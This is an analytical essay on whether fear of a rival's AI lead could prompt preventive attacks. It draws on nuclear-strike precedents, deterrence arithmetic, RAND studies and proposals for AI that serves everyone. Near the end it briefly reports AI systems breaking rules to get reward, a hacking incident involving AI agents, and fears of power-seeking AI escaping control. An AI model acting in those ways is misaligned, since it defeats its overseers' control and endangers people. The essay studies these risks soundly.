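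Scholars dispute whether the raid delayed Iraq's pursuit of nuclear weapons. Dan Reiter (2005), in *Preventive Attacks against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, argues that it caused little delay. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and French technicians and international inspectors would probably have noticed an attempt. After the raid Saddam turned to secret uranium enrichment and, on Reiter's account, expanded the nuclear programme's staff from about 400 to 7,000. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, goes further and argues that the attack set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before.

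Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, view such attacks more favourably, pointing out that France, Iraq's main supplier, refused to help the nuclear programme after Israel's raid. Both accounts could be correct, since the raid may have closed one route to a bomb and made Saddam more determined to find another. But a decade later Iraq had a large enrichment effort, and only the Gulf War of 1991 and the inspections that followed ended it.

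Israel's attack on Syria in September 2007 was arguably more successful. Israel bombed a reactor at al-Kibar that Syria was building with North Korean help and had not yet started. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert had first asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush thought the mission would be easy but that attacking a sovereign country without warning would cause "severe blowback", and Israel then destroyed the reactor on its own. Syria did not retaliate, and it bulldozed the site, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more. Few governments condemned Israel. Nobody had tried to negotiate with Syria over the reactor, presumably because a public demand would have warned Syria that an attack might come.

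Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers found in 2010, changed the speed of centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant while showing the operators normal readings. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that it may have ruined about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges there. The operation did not start a war, but it caused little delay, because Iran replaced the centrifuges within months and went on accumulating enriched uranium.

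### Iran since June 2025

Iran had already agreed in 2015 to limit the shift in power by restricting uranium enrichment and admitting inspectors in return for sanctions relief. President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018, although Iran was complying, and Iran later began enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade. In this case the stronger side left the agreement first, which gave Iran a reason to doubt the next one.

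New talks began in April 2025. On 12 June the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and Israel attacked the next day. The United States also struck the main nuclear sites, and the fighting stopped after twelve days. An attack had also become less risky for Israel, because in 2024 it had badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's Lebanese ally, and damaged Iran's air defences.

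According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the campaign destroyed or badly damaged every enrichment plant Iran was known to have except one at Isfahan, which it had declared only on 12 June. But the attackers and the inspectors lost track of much of what remained. Iran has not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites. The Jerusalem Post's *UN nuclear watchdog raises alarm over uninspected Iran uranium enrichment plant* reported that the IAEA does not know exactly where the Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. The agency last estimated Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% at 440.9 kilograms, a figure that EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) dates to 13 June 2025, the day the bombing started.

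Eight months later the same countries were at war again. In his State of the Union address in February 2026, Trump said that Iran had restarted its nuclear programme, which he had earlier described as "obliterated". On 28 February, during another round of talks, the United States and Israel launched hundreds of air strikes and killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Their stated aims included regime change, so this was not purely preventive action. Iran fired missiles at American allies across the region and blocked trade through the Strait of Hormuz, which caused a worldwide fuel shortage. By November the US Department of Defense put its own spending on the war at $48.3 billion. An attack of this kind can do far more harm than the one on Osirak, which killed eleven people.

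A ceasefire in April and a memorandum in June failed to end the war. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) described talks as stalled on 7 December, with both sides still exchanging strikes and a US naval blockade in force. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said the day before that "there is no trust". Trump has said new Israeli strikes would "make sense", according to CBS News' *Live Updates*.

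The attacks have certainly set back Iran's capacity to enrich uranium, but it is too early to say whether they will keep it from a bomb. *A Turn to Nuclear Counterproliferation*, a paper from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, warns that states that already wanted nuclear weapons for their security may want them more after an attack. Iran also has much less reason to believe that negotiating will protect it, since the bombing began during talks both times.

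### A false alarm in Iraq

The invasion of Iraq in 2003 was preventive action against a shift in power that was not happening. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. UN inspectors returned in November. In March the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported that they had found no evidence of a revival. The United States and its allies invaded anyway. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country afterwards, concluded that Saddam had ended the nuclear programme in 1991 and that his ability to restart it had declined since.

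The attackers also underestimated the cost. The White House budget director had suggested $50 billion to $60 billion, but by 2011 Congress had approved about $800 billion. In the model from the previous section, both errors make war more likely.

Saddam Hussein could have done more to show that he had no hidden weapons programme. After his capture he told an American interrogator that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about what the United States would do. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro treat the Iraq war as a leading example of their argument that prevention depends on what rivals can see. Washington could not rule out a hidden programme, and Iraq could not easily prove that it had none, even if it had disarmed. A developer that had paused its work on superintelligence might also struggle to prove it, particularly if it wanted to keep a rival unsure of its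 strength.

### What the statistics add

To avoid picking cases that suit an argument, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear facilities in a country without nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as seriously considered if, for example, a leader authorised a strike that never took place, a government asked another state to help with it, or cabinet-level officials argued for it in private.

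They found that a state was more likely to attack another's nuclear program, or seriously consider attacking it, when the two had fought before, when the state building the bomb was highly autocratic and when their foreign-policy interests diverged. The estimated coefficient for earlier violent conflict was 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. If earlier violence made no difference, an estimate at least that far from zero would turn up in about one in 200 samples. According to FORRT's entry on the study in an online atlas of replications, other researchers got the same figures from the original data and code. This rules out a calculation error, but it does not test whether the result holds with different data or another model.

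The same study found that neither the prospect of military retaliation nor fear of international condemnation seemed to deter states. But in cases from Fuhrmann's survey, the United States held back from bombing China and North Korea partly because of the likely military consequences. The results may differ partly because the study counts attacks that states considered together with attacks they made, and a government can seriously consider a strike and then drop it out of fear. The study also leaves out targets that already had nuclear weapons, the ones best able to retaliate, so its finding about retaliation is weak evidence of what China or the United States would risk against the other.

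Autocracy may also be a poor guide to which AI leader other states would find threatening. In Fuhrmann's survey, every state without nuclear weapons whose nuclear programme was attacked was undemocratic, even though many democracies had considered or built a bomb. This might suggest that an American AI leader would alarm others less than a Chinese one, but the peacetime attackers were mostly democracies judging autocracies, and China may not find a powerful democracy reassuring.

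A statistical study of armed conflict in general by Sobek, Foster and Robison finds that the risk rises as a state gets closer to having nuclear weapons. This fits the earlier argument that a declining state may wait and attack shortly before the jump in its rival's power. But waiting has a practical drawback, because the peacetime strikes that delayed a programme came well before a bomb was imminent. Governments that act that early have the weakest evidence and the least support in international law. If they wait for better evidence, the programme may have spread to more sites than they can find.

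Such attacks have been rare. Writing in 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps counted only two peacetime strikes since 1941, both by Israel. Most other attacks took place in wars already under way. They thought a strike on Iran was less likely than press coverage implied, partly because Iran and Israel had never fought each other directly. The two countries exchanged direct strikes in 2024, so by June 2025 they had the history of direct fighting that Fuhrmann and Kreps's research had singled out. Fuhrmann and Kreps also warned that Iran had dispersed its facilities and might have secret ones. Both warnings have held up well.

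### Germany in 1914

None of the nuclear cases shows whether fear of decline can start a war between great powers. Rendall and colleagues cite Dale Copeland's *The Origins of Major War* (2000) to support the claim that it has. Copeland argues that a major war is most likely when the strongest military power expects a deep and irreversible decline. He thinks Germany was in that position in 1914. Its army was the best in Europe, but Russia planned to enlarge its peacetime army by about 40% by 1917 and was building railways that would bring troops to the border faster. That spring the chief of the German general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, told the foreign minister that Russia would be too strong in two or three years and that he saw no alternative to a preventive war.

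Many historians accept that such fears mattered. Copeland also claims, more controversially, that the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, wanted a major war by July and spent the crisis making sure that it happened and that Russia got the blame.

Jack Levy (1990), in *Preferences, Constraints, and Choices in July 1914*, interprets the same crisis as a German gamble. Levy argues that German leaders most wanted a local war in which Austria-Hungary crushed Serbia, and were willing to risk war with Russia and France, but did not want a war that included Britain. On the night of 29 July, when Britain seemed likely to fight, Bethmann telegraphed Vienna, urging it to stop at Belgrade and negotiate. Copeland dismisses these telegrams as an attempt to make Germany look innocent, but Levy thinks Bethmann sent them because the gamble was going wrong.

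Levy's account seems to need fewer assumptions, since Copeland has to explain away the chancellor's attempts to pull back. But Levy's rebuttal is only partly comforting, because it is consistent with Fearon's point that fear of decline made German leaders much more willing to risk war. Neither side proposed a limit on Russia's build-up, so we cannot tell from this case whether a deal over the shift in power would have prevented the war.

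### Who gets attacked

The states that have suffered peacetime attacks on their nuclear programmes were much weaker than their attackers. Iraq and Syria each had one main site, and neither was close to a bomb. Iran was stronger and had spread out its facilities, so the war against it has been more expensive. The United States and the Soviet Union each considered attacking China's nuclear programme but held back.

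No state has attacked the territory of a nuclear-armed state to stop it from acquiring a new technology. The closest case is Iraq's firing of Scud missiles at Dimona in 1991, when Israel had probably had nuclear weapons for more than two decades. The missiles came nowhere near the reactor, and Iraq was already under American bombing and had little left to protect, so it was not trying to prevent a shift in power. Neither superpower launched a preventive attack while the other developed hydrogen bombs, long-range missiles and missile-carrying submarines. The Soviet Union also did not use force against the missile defences that President Reagan proposed in 1983, although they alarmed its leaders. But those technologies took years to build and deploy, which gave the other side time to respond. There is no clear precedent for a nuclear power expecting a rival's new technology to cancel its deterrent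 within months.

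## Whether rivals should expect AI to shift power decisively

Even people who expect superintelligence within a few years disagree about whether it would cause the large, sudden loss of power that could give a rival reason to attack. Much of the disagreement is about nuclear weapons and how long a lead in AI would last.

### What would count as a shift

In the earlier example, A's chance of winning a war rose from 30% to 80%. It's hard to give such a figure for a war between the United States and China, because each could destroy the other's cities even while losing on the battlefield. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) observes that the United States might eventually win an all-out war with China but would not risk losing a major city to do so. As long as both sides can retaliate, better AI adds little to what either could take from the other by force. If AI removed one side's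 ability to retaliate, the shift in power would be enormous.

A rival could also lose a great deal even if its nuclear forces remained intact. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, counts China as almost totally disempowered if the Communist Party has fallen or the country is no longer a great power. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written that democracies might use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and bring about an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 even though it had tens of thousands of nuclear weapons.

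AI could change the balance of power in several ways that have little to do with weapons. *Superpowers and AGI* (Center for a New American Security, 2026) considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs at a human level on a wide variety of tasks. Besides new military capabilities, it discusses faster economic growth, control over the global flow of information, political upheaval at home and loss of control over the AI itself. A nuclear deterrent offers little protection against most of these. But a government that would risk nuclear war to survive might not risk it to stay a great power, and Soviet leaders did not take that risk in 1991.

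The damage from an attack is just as hard to estimate. In the model, a war that destroys half of everything is never worth starting so long as the declining state keeps some say over the terms afterwards, and a full nuclear exchange would destroy more than that. A rival would therefore look for a more limited attack. Katzke and Futerman think it might choose a cyberattack, conventional strikes or even tactical nuclear weapons, and count on the leader's fear of nuclear war to keep the conflict limited. The expected damage would then depend mostly on the chance that the conflict escalated anyway.

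### The case for a large and sudden shift

The main reason to expect a sudden shift is that AI could speed up AI research. AI systems already do much of the engineering work at AI companies. If they took over the research as well, each generation could help build the next one faster, which researchers call an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues add that AI could also improve chips and the factories that make them, and that success would attract more investment. They cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, in which more than half saw at least an even chance that, once AI outperformed people at most tasks, technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years.

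Faster progress makes any given lead more valuable. Suppose two developers follow the same path a year apart. If some useful measure of capability doubles every six months, the leader is always ahead by a factor of four. If research speeds up until the measure doubles every month, the same one-year lead becomes a factor of 2¹² = 4,096, even though the follower has not slowed down. A rival that is content to be a year behind today may therefore have good reason to worry about being a year behind later.

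How much rivals should worry depends on how fast AI advances. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect roughly a century's worth of technological progress in a decade if AI development continues without an agreement to slow it. A one-year lead would then equal about ten years of progress at the old pace. That would matter greatly in a conventional war, but a country whose nuclear forces are ten years out of date can usually still retaliate. Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive military advantage requires an extremely rapid or discontinuous leap, because rivals could otherwise build their own systems and keep up. They argue that the AI must also be able to undermine nuclear deterrence.

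According to The Washington Times (2025), Jim Mitre of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, told the Senate Armed Services Committee in March 2025 that AGI might suddenly produce a "decisive wonder weapon". He gave the example of a cyberattack so effective that the victim could not strike back in cyberspace. The victim could still retaliate with nuclear weapons, unless the attack also reached the systems that control them. But such a weapon would need no new factories or aircraft, so it could arrive much faster than most military technology.

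### Whether nuclear retaliation would survive

An attacker could escape nuclear retaliation in roughly three ways. It could find and destroy the other side's submarines and mobile launchers, shoot down the missiles that survived, or disable the communications through which leaders order a launch. Better sensors and analysis might help with the search, better interceptors with the missiles, and better hacking with the communications.

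Success would have to be almost complete. Suppose a country has 60 mobile launchers and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one. On average three survive, and the chance that none survives is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. At 99% per launcher, there is still a 45% risk that at least one survives. The attacker needs 99.9% to bring the risk down to about 6%, and it can't rehearse the attack on real targets.

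The other side can also respond. James Fearon, whose theory of war underlies the bargaining model, addressed the question in an essay for Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). According to Rendall and colleagues' summary, he argues that countermeasures could defeat these approaches and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome such countermeasures. A country that feared for its 60 launchers could, for example, build more, add decoys or use AI to hide them better.

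Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani reach a similar conclusion in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025). They doubt that AI will give any state enough confidence in a disarming strike to risk its own cities on it. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026), by Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues, offers some support from research on conventional war. They compare hiding with finding and cyber offence with cyber defence, and advise the US military to use AI for deception and cyber resilience as well as for fielding larger numbers of weapons. If they are right, AI will also help the side that is hiding.

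The arithmetic about launchers assumes that each one survives or fails independently, so large numbers offer protection. An attack on the communications they all depend on could disable them together. Nuclear command systems are supposed to be isolated from outside networks, and IAPS lists this among the reasons to doubt that AI could disarm China. But Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz was also cut off from the internet, and Stuxnet still infected it. Command systems therefore look more vulnerable than submarines.

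Rendall and colleagues are less willing than Fearon to rule anything out. They suggest that speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas speculating about how humans could defeat them. Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define something we cannot yet conceive of, and they reply that a danger can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. This is a fair answer to anyone who claims certainty, but it gives a rival no reason to expect disarmament within months of the leader's success. Physics limits what sensors can detect under the sea, and even a superintelligent designer would have to build and deploy its weapons. Fearon's argument seems to weaken after the first few years, because the lagging country would have to keep inventing countermeasures with inferior AI.

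The technical case for a decisive strategic advantage therefore looks weak in the short run. Patell and Guest report that Coates also considers it unlikely that a single country would gain one from having powerful AI to itself. The danger is that governments might not be reassured. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) warns that countries that fear for their deterrent will take large risks to preserve it. They might, for instance, delegate launch decisions to machines. Rendall and colleagues point out that the Soviet "dead hand" system was a step in that direction, and they think automation might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. Even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make such a state quick to fire in a crisis, which would be pre-emption rather than prevention.

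### Followers and slow adoption

A lead also has to last long enough to be useful, and theft could shorten it. Rendall and colleagues cite *Against racing to AGI*, among other works, for the view that spying could make any advantage short-lived. Rivals could also shorten a lead through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

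Chinese developers have stayed fairly close behind the frontier. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* judged it a very good model but noted that Moonshot itself did not place it at the frontier. At today's pace of progress, a gap of a few months gives the leader little time to exploit its advantage, so a country in this position is well placed to avoid being overtaken decisively.

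A fast follower's position might not stay comfortable during an intelligence explosion. If capability doubles every month, a copy that is three months old has only an eighth of the leader's capability, so one theft would not be enough to keep up. A follower can distil only a model whose outputs it can obtain, and the leader might keep its best systems for its own research. Stealing the model avoids that problem, but the thief then needs enough chips to run it. Fast following is therefore more reassuring about the present than about an intelligence explosion, the case that rivals fear most.

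Even a leader that stayed well ahead would have to turn AI into usable power. CNAS argues that AGI would need to perform valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, and that turning capability into power could sometimes fail altogether. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, similarly treats developing advanced AI, applying it in the armed forces and adopting it across the economy as separate contests, so a country might win one and lose another. Fearon adds that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production.

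These delays matter to the bargaining model because a gradual shift gives the leader time to compensate its rivals. The argument from slow adoption seems strong where power depends on shipyards, trained soldiers or economic growth. It is much weaker for cyber weapons, which a government could use soon after its AI developed them.

### How likely an attack is

Burdette and Demelash (2025) study this question most directly in their RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They define AGI as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, assume that rapid progress towards it continues, and ask how this would affect international stability.

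Their framework has four variables, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, quotes from RAND's published version. A government considers what kind of power shift it expects, how well each way of preventing it would work, and what each would cost. It also considers whether conflict with the rival is inevitable, either because the rival will attack or because it will make excessive demands once stronger. The first three variables correspond closely to the terms of the bargaining model. The fourth adds the rival's intentions and is the one an inclusive pledge could most plausibly change.

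Burdette and Demelash find the risk of preventive action highest when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first mover's advantage to last. But before attacking, a government would also have to believe that the shift would leave it at the mercy of enemies committed to its destruction, that force could prevent this, and that the fighting would not grow into a general war that destroyed it anyway. Clark concludes that the risk depends largely on whether national leaders believe in AGI at all.

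Burdette and Demelash work through three scenarios and conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms. They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop another state from getting one. The abstract of the later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reports the same two findings.

The more likely attacker is therefore the leader, striking a follower that is about to catch up. The bargaining model suggests one reason. A state that already has AGI could use it to fight, which might reduce both its own losses and the other side's ability to retaliate. If AI reduced the damage from war from half of everything to a fifth, a power shift of 25 percentage points would be enough to make war unavoidable, whereas before no possible shift would have been large enough. The leader would also know from experience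 what the technology could do, whereas a follower trying to prevent a monopoly would have to attack the stronger side based on a forecast.

The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to keep its monopoly on the bomb, which gives some reason to doubt that a leader in AI would attack a rival. A leader with a large advantage might also prefer threats to force, or might not mind if others obtained systems that it had already surpassed. Still, Burdette and Demelash's finding gives China a reason to worry about American AI even if the United States intended to share the benefits generously, because the United States might attack a Chinese project to keep control of the technology.

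Jacob Stokes, writing for CNAS, advises the US government to hold an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. He writes that Washington should consider military strikes, including preventive ones, on the data centres involved if a surprise breakthrough brought China close to AGI first. He also advises preparing to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China gets it first. For a country that had fallen behind, theft would be a much less dangerous remedy than bombing, as long as it could steal the technology quickly enough.

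An attack would also have to work. RAND's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and that intelligence about the other side's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, so missiles can reach such buildings. But the strikes came during an existing war, in countries without nuclear weapons, and did not stop anyone from developing AI.

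Governments and companies could make attacks even less promising. Burdette and Demelash suggest running AI development in dispersed, hardened data centres with spare capacity, so that it does not depend on a few vulnerable sites. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States concentrate on this kind of resilience, and on defences against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down.

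Burdette returned to the subject with three RAND colleagues in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* (2025). Preventive war is one of the six. The others are opportunistic aggression by a state that has grown stronger, cheaper warfare, domestic upheaval that leaders try to deflect abroad, accidents, and bad advice from AI systems. According to RAND's summary, the four researchers consider all six unlikely to start a major war directly, because nuclear deterrence still discourages aggression and leaders usually try to manage crises.

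That reassurance applies to war but not to sabotage. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race as a series of games in which mutual sabotage can be the equilibrium, meaning that neither side does better by giving it up alone. The prospect of a "wonder weapon" makes the situation less stable. Root also finds that conditions for cooperation could emerge once the players consider shared dangers, such as misuse or loss of control.

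### The assumptions behind racing

Katzke and Futerman are much more worried about war, but they are answering a narrower question. They ask what else would follow if the assumptions behind the case for an American race to superintelligence were true. Those assumptions are that superintelligence gives whoever builds it first a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to ensure their own survival. Under these assumptions, the Chinese government would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack it.

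They see three ways that racing might not carry a serious risk of war. The rival might not understand what superintelligence means, but this contradicts the assumption that governments are well informed. The project might stay secret, but it would need so many chips and so much electricity that secrecy is probably impossible. Or the rival might think it can win, but then the race is close and the United States could lose it.

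This is a strong objection to anyone who recommends racing and dismisses the danger of attack. Rendall and colleagues make a similar point about Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who in 2024 urged the United States to build a healthy lead and use part of it to make AI safe. They say he seemed to assume that China would not go to war in the meantime. But the argument doesn't show that an attack is likely, because the assumptions may be false or governments may not believe them. So Burdette and Demelash can be right that war is improbable, and Katzke and Futerman can also be right that it would be a serious danger if everyone accepted the case for racing.

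The two sides of the debate also disagree about what game the states are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer that neither did. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* analyses the race in these terms and finds that much depends on how large an advantage each side expects from being first. Katzke and Futerman think the race is better described as a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back if the other does too, but will race if it expects the other to. In their view, states have reason to hold back because even the winner risks war, loss of control and the end of its own political system. An agreement is easier to keep in a trust dilemma, since a state that believes the other is complying has no reason to cheat. Whether governments are in a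 trust dilemma depends on whether they take the dangers of winning seriously.

### Why beliefs matter more than facts

A government has to decide whether to attack before anyone knows what superintelligence can do, so its decision depends heavily on how likely it thinks superintelligence is to be decisive. Suppose China now expects 0.40 of the pie. It will keep that share if American superintelligence isn't decisive, but will be left with 0.05 if it is. A limited attack would have a 60% chance of ending the American lead and would change nothing if it failed, but any attack could escalate into nuclear war.

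If China thinks there is a 50% chance that superintelligence will be decisive, waiting is worth 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.225. An attack that does not escalate is worth 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.225 = 0.33. If nuclear war would leave China with nothing, attacking is better than waiting if the chance of escalation is below 32% (1 − 0.225/0.33). China might well regard nuclear war as worse than losing the whole pie, so the last column of the table uses a value of −1 for it.

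| China's estimate of the chance that superintelligence is decisive | Highest acceptable risk of escalation if nuclear war is worth 0 | Highest acceptable risk if nuclear war is worth −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 2% |
| 50% | 32% | 8% |
| 90% | 69% | 15% |

A real government should accept less risk than the table shows, because a successful strike would probably only buy time and a failed one could bring retaliation short of nuclear war. But a government that is nearly sure of being overwhelmed will still accept several times as much risk as a sceptical one, even if the sceptics turn out to be right.

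Uncertainty about the present balance of power adds to the problem. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already compromised its systems. They also point to Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and whose status China disputes. A government with no intention of bombing data centres might still take more risks over Taiwan if it thought the chips would decide who led in AI.

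Contributors to the volume that includes Fearon's essay disagree about when the danger is greatest. Mitre and colleagues summarise the debate as one over whether it could be greatest in the ambiguous period before AGI arrives or during the race itself. Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could make relations more stable, presumably because governments would no longer have to guess whether AI will shift power decisively. That would help if the answer were reassuring, but if it confirmed a rival's fears, the rival would have much better evidence that it should act and only a short time to do so. Rendall and colleagues think a state would be especially likely to risk war if the other side's AI was evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion.

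### What Washington and Beijing have said

American officials often talk as though leading in AI will bring a decisive advantage. In September 2026 President Trump said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that the United States was ahead of China and would stay ahead. His administration has made global dominance in AI an official aim. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Chinese analysts could reasonably conclude from such statements that Washington expects a large shift in power and intends to benefit from it.

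American policy has been less consistent than the rhetoric. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government convinced that a small lead would be decisive would probably not let its rival buy chips that could help it catch up. Trump and Xi Jinping also discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and, according to CNAS, told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

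Chinese leaders say much less about winning. In his July 2026 speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi promoted open-source AI and, according to Transformer, presented China as a partner for other countries. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide China's AI industry as it does Silicon Valley's. Rendall and colleagues go further and argue that China does not yet appear intent on racing to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks people and organisations associated with the United States constructed almost all of the story of such a race.

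However, the Chinese leadership has heard the more alarming arguments. In 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on global AI governance warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay makes it harder to assume that Beijing will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. A government that takes an intelligence explosion seriously has at least considered one premise of a preventive attack, though the danger to human survival described in the essay comes from AI itself, not from American domination.

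Public statements are weak evidence of what either government privately expects. Beijing might keep quiet about a fear of American superintelligence to avoid looking weak, or because it hasn't decided what to do. Trump's claims may be meant mostly for voters and investors. But a rival has to judge intentions partly from such statements and can't safely assume they are insincere.

To learn how officials would react, RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of "Day After" simulations with policymakers, academics, industry leaders and international partners. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the format of one such exercise, Two Moonshots. Participants receive a scenario that is both an immediate crisis for American security and a sign of where AI is heading. Someone playing the National Security Advisor then leads a discussion of what it means and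 how the United States should respond. Such exercises can show where the United States lacks plans, but they are poor evidence of whether China would attack, since the participants are deciding what Washington should do.

### A danger that a promise cannot remove

So far the rival has feared that the leader will use superintelligence against it. It may also fear that the leader will lose control of the system. Even a sincere promise to serve everyone would not remove this second fear, because an AI that has escaped its makers will not carry out their intentions.

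Suppose China fully trusts the American promise and expects to keep its 0.40 from the table, but sees a 10% chance that the AI escapes control with results as bad as nuclear war, which it values at −1. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 0.40 − 0.1 = 0.26. If a limited attack again has a 60% chance of ending the project, and with it the danger, China would do better to attack as long as the risk of nuclear war is below about 6%. That is close to the 8% it would accept if it did not fear the AI escaping control but saw a 50% chance of American domination. This assumes that nobody else would build the same dangerous system afterwards. If others would, the attack would achieve much less.

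Loss of control is a practical concern. Rendall and colleagues argue that current AI systems already knowingly break rules to get reward, and they cite investigations into a 2026 hacking incident that involved OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the 2023 survey, 40% of the researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Katzke and Futerman point out that the danger should be greatest if AI improves extremely fast, which would give the leader a decisive advantage but leave its developers little time to find mistakes. An AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the country that built it.

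A rival could mistake an accident for an attack. In another of RAND's exercises, Robot Insurgency, participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They found that other countries' response would depend heavily on establishing who or what was responsible. If such agents came from the leader's laboratory, a rival would have to decide whether to believe that nobody had ordered the attack, possibly while its own systems were failing.

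The leader does not want to lose control either, so this problem differs from the fear of a broken promise. Rendall and colleagues suggest that this shared interest could lead countries to share methods for making AI safe, much as the United States gave the Soviet Union information during the Cold War about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Such methods would not show what the leader meant to do with its AI. *Against racing to AGI* notes that evidence against a takeover by misaligned AI may make catastrophic misuse more likely. A rival convinced that the leader could control its superintelligence would have more reason to care about the leader's intentions.

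## Whether a promise to serve everyone changes a rival's choice

A leading AI project that promises to serve everyone is trying to address doubts about its intentions in advance. Whether the promise makes an attack less likely depends on whether the rival believes it and whether the people who would order the attack would benefit from the promise.

### The case for including everyone

The idea is more than twenty years old. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines a small group of programmers whose AI is about to become powerful enough to decide humanity's future. He thinks the AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and act only where those wishes largely agree. The programmers should not simply give it their own values, and their wishes would count for no more than anyone else's.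 One of his reasons is that people alive today would then have no motive to fight over how the AI starts out.

Yudkowsky tests the idea on people who seem very unlikely to accept it. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are building a superintelligence and ask what they would advise an atheist American Jew who was also building one. The American would ignore advice to follow the Quran. The most they could hope for is that he would build it to serve everyone, including Muslims, and their best argument would be that he would want them to do the same.

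This gives cautious builders a reason to include each other, but other people might also start a fight. Yudkowsky sets aside projects whose builders just want to take over the world or don't worry about being wrong. He then asks whether the rest would have anything left to fight over, and answers, "I honestly don't know." Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, objected that Yudkowsky discounts the politics that come before superintelligence. The objection is serious because a government considering sabotage is not a cautious AI project and may not care how the programmers reasoned.

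*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) pays more attention to governments. Bostrom warns that a state falling behind in a winner-takes-all race might launch a desperate strike, and that the leader might foresee this and strike first. Part of his answer is to share the benefits widely, because people have less reason to fight over who builds superintelligence if everyone would benefit equally from any project's success. He also thinks Yudkowsky's proposal could win over groups that would reject any compromise. A member of the Taliban and a Swedish humanist would both dislike a compromise that let girls attend school only until ninth grade. But each could accept an AI guided by what humanity would want on reflection, because each expects that humanity would then agree with them.

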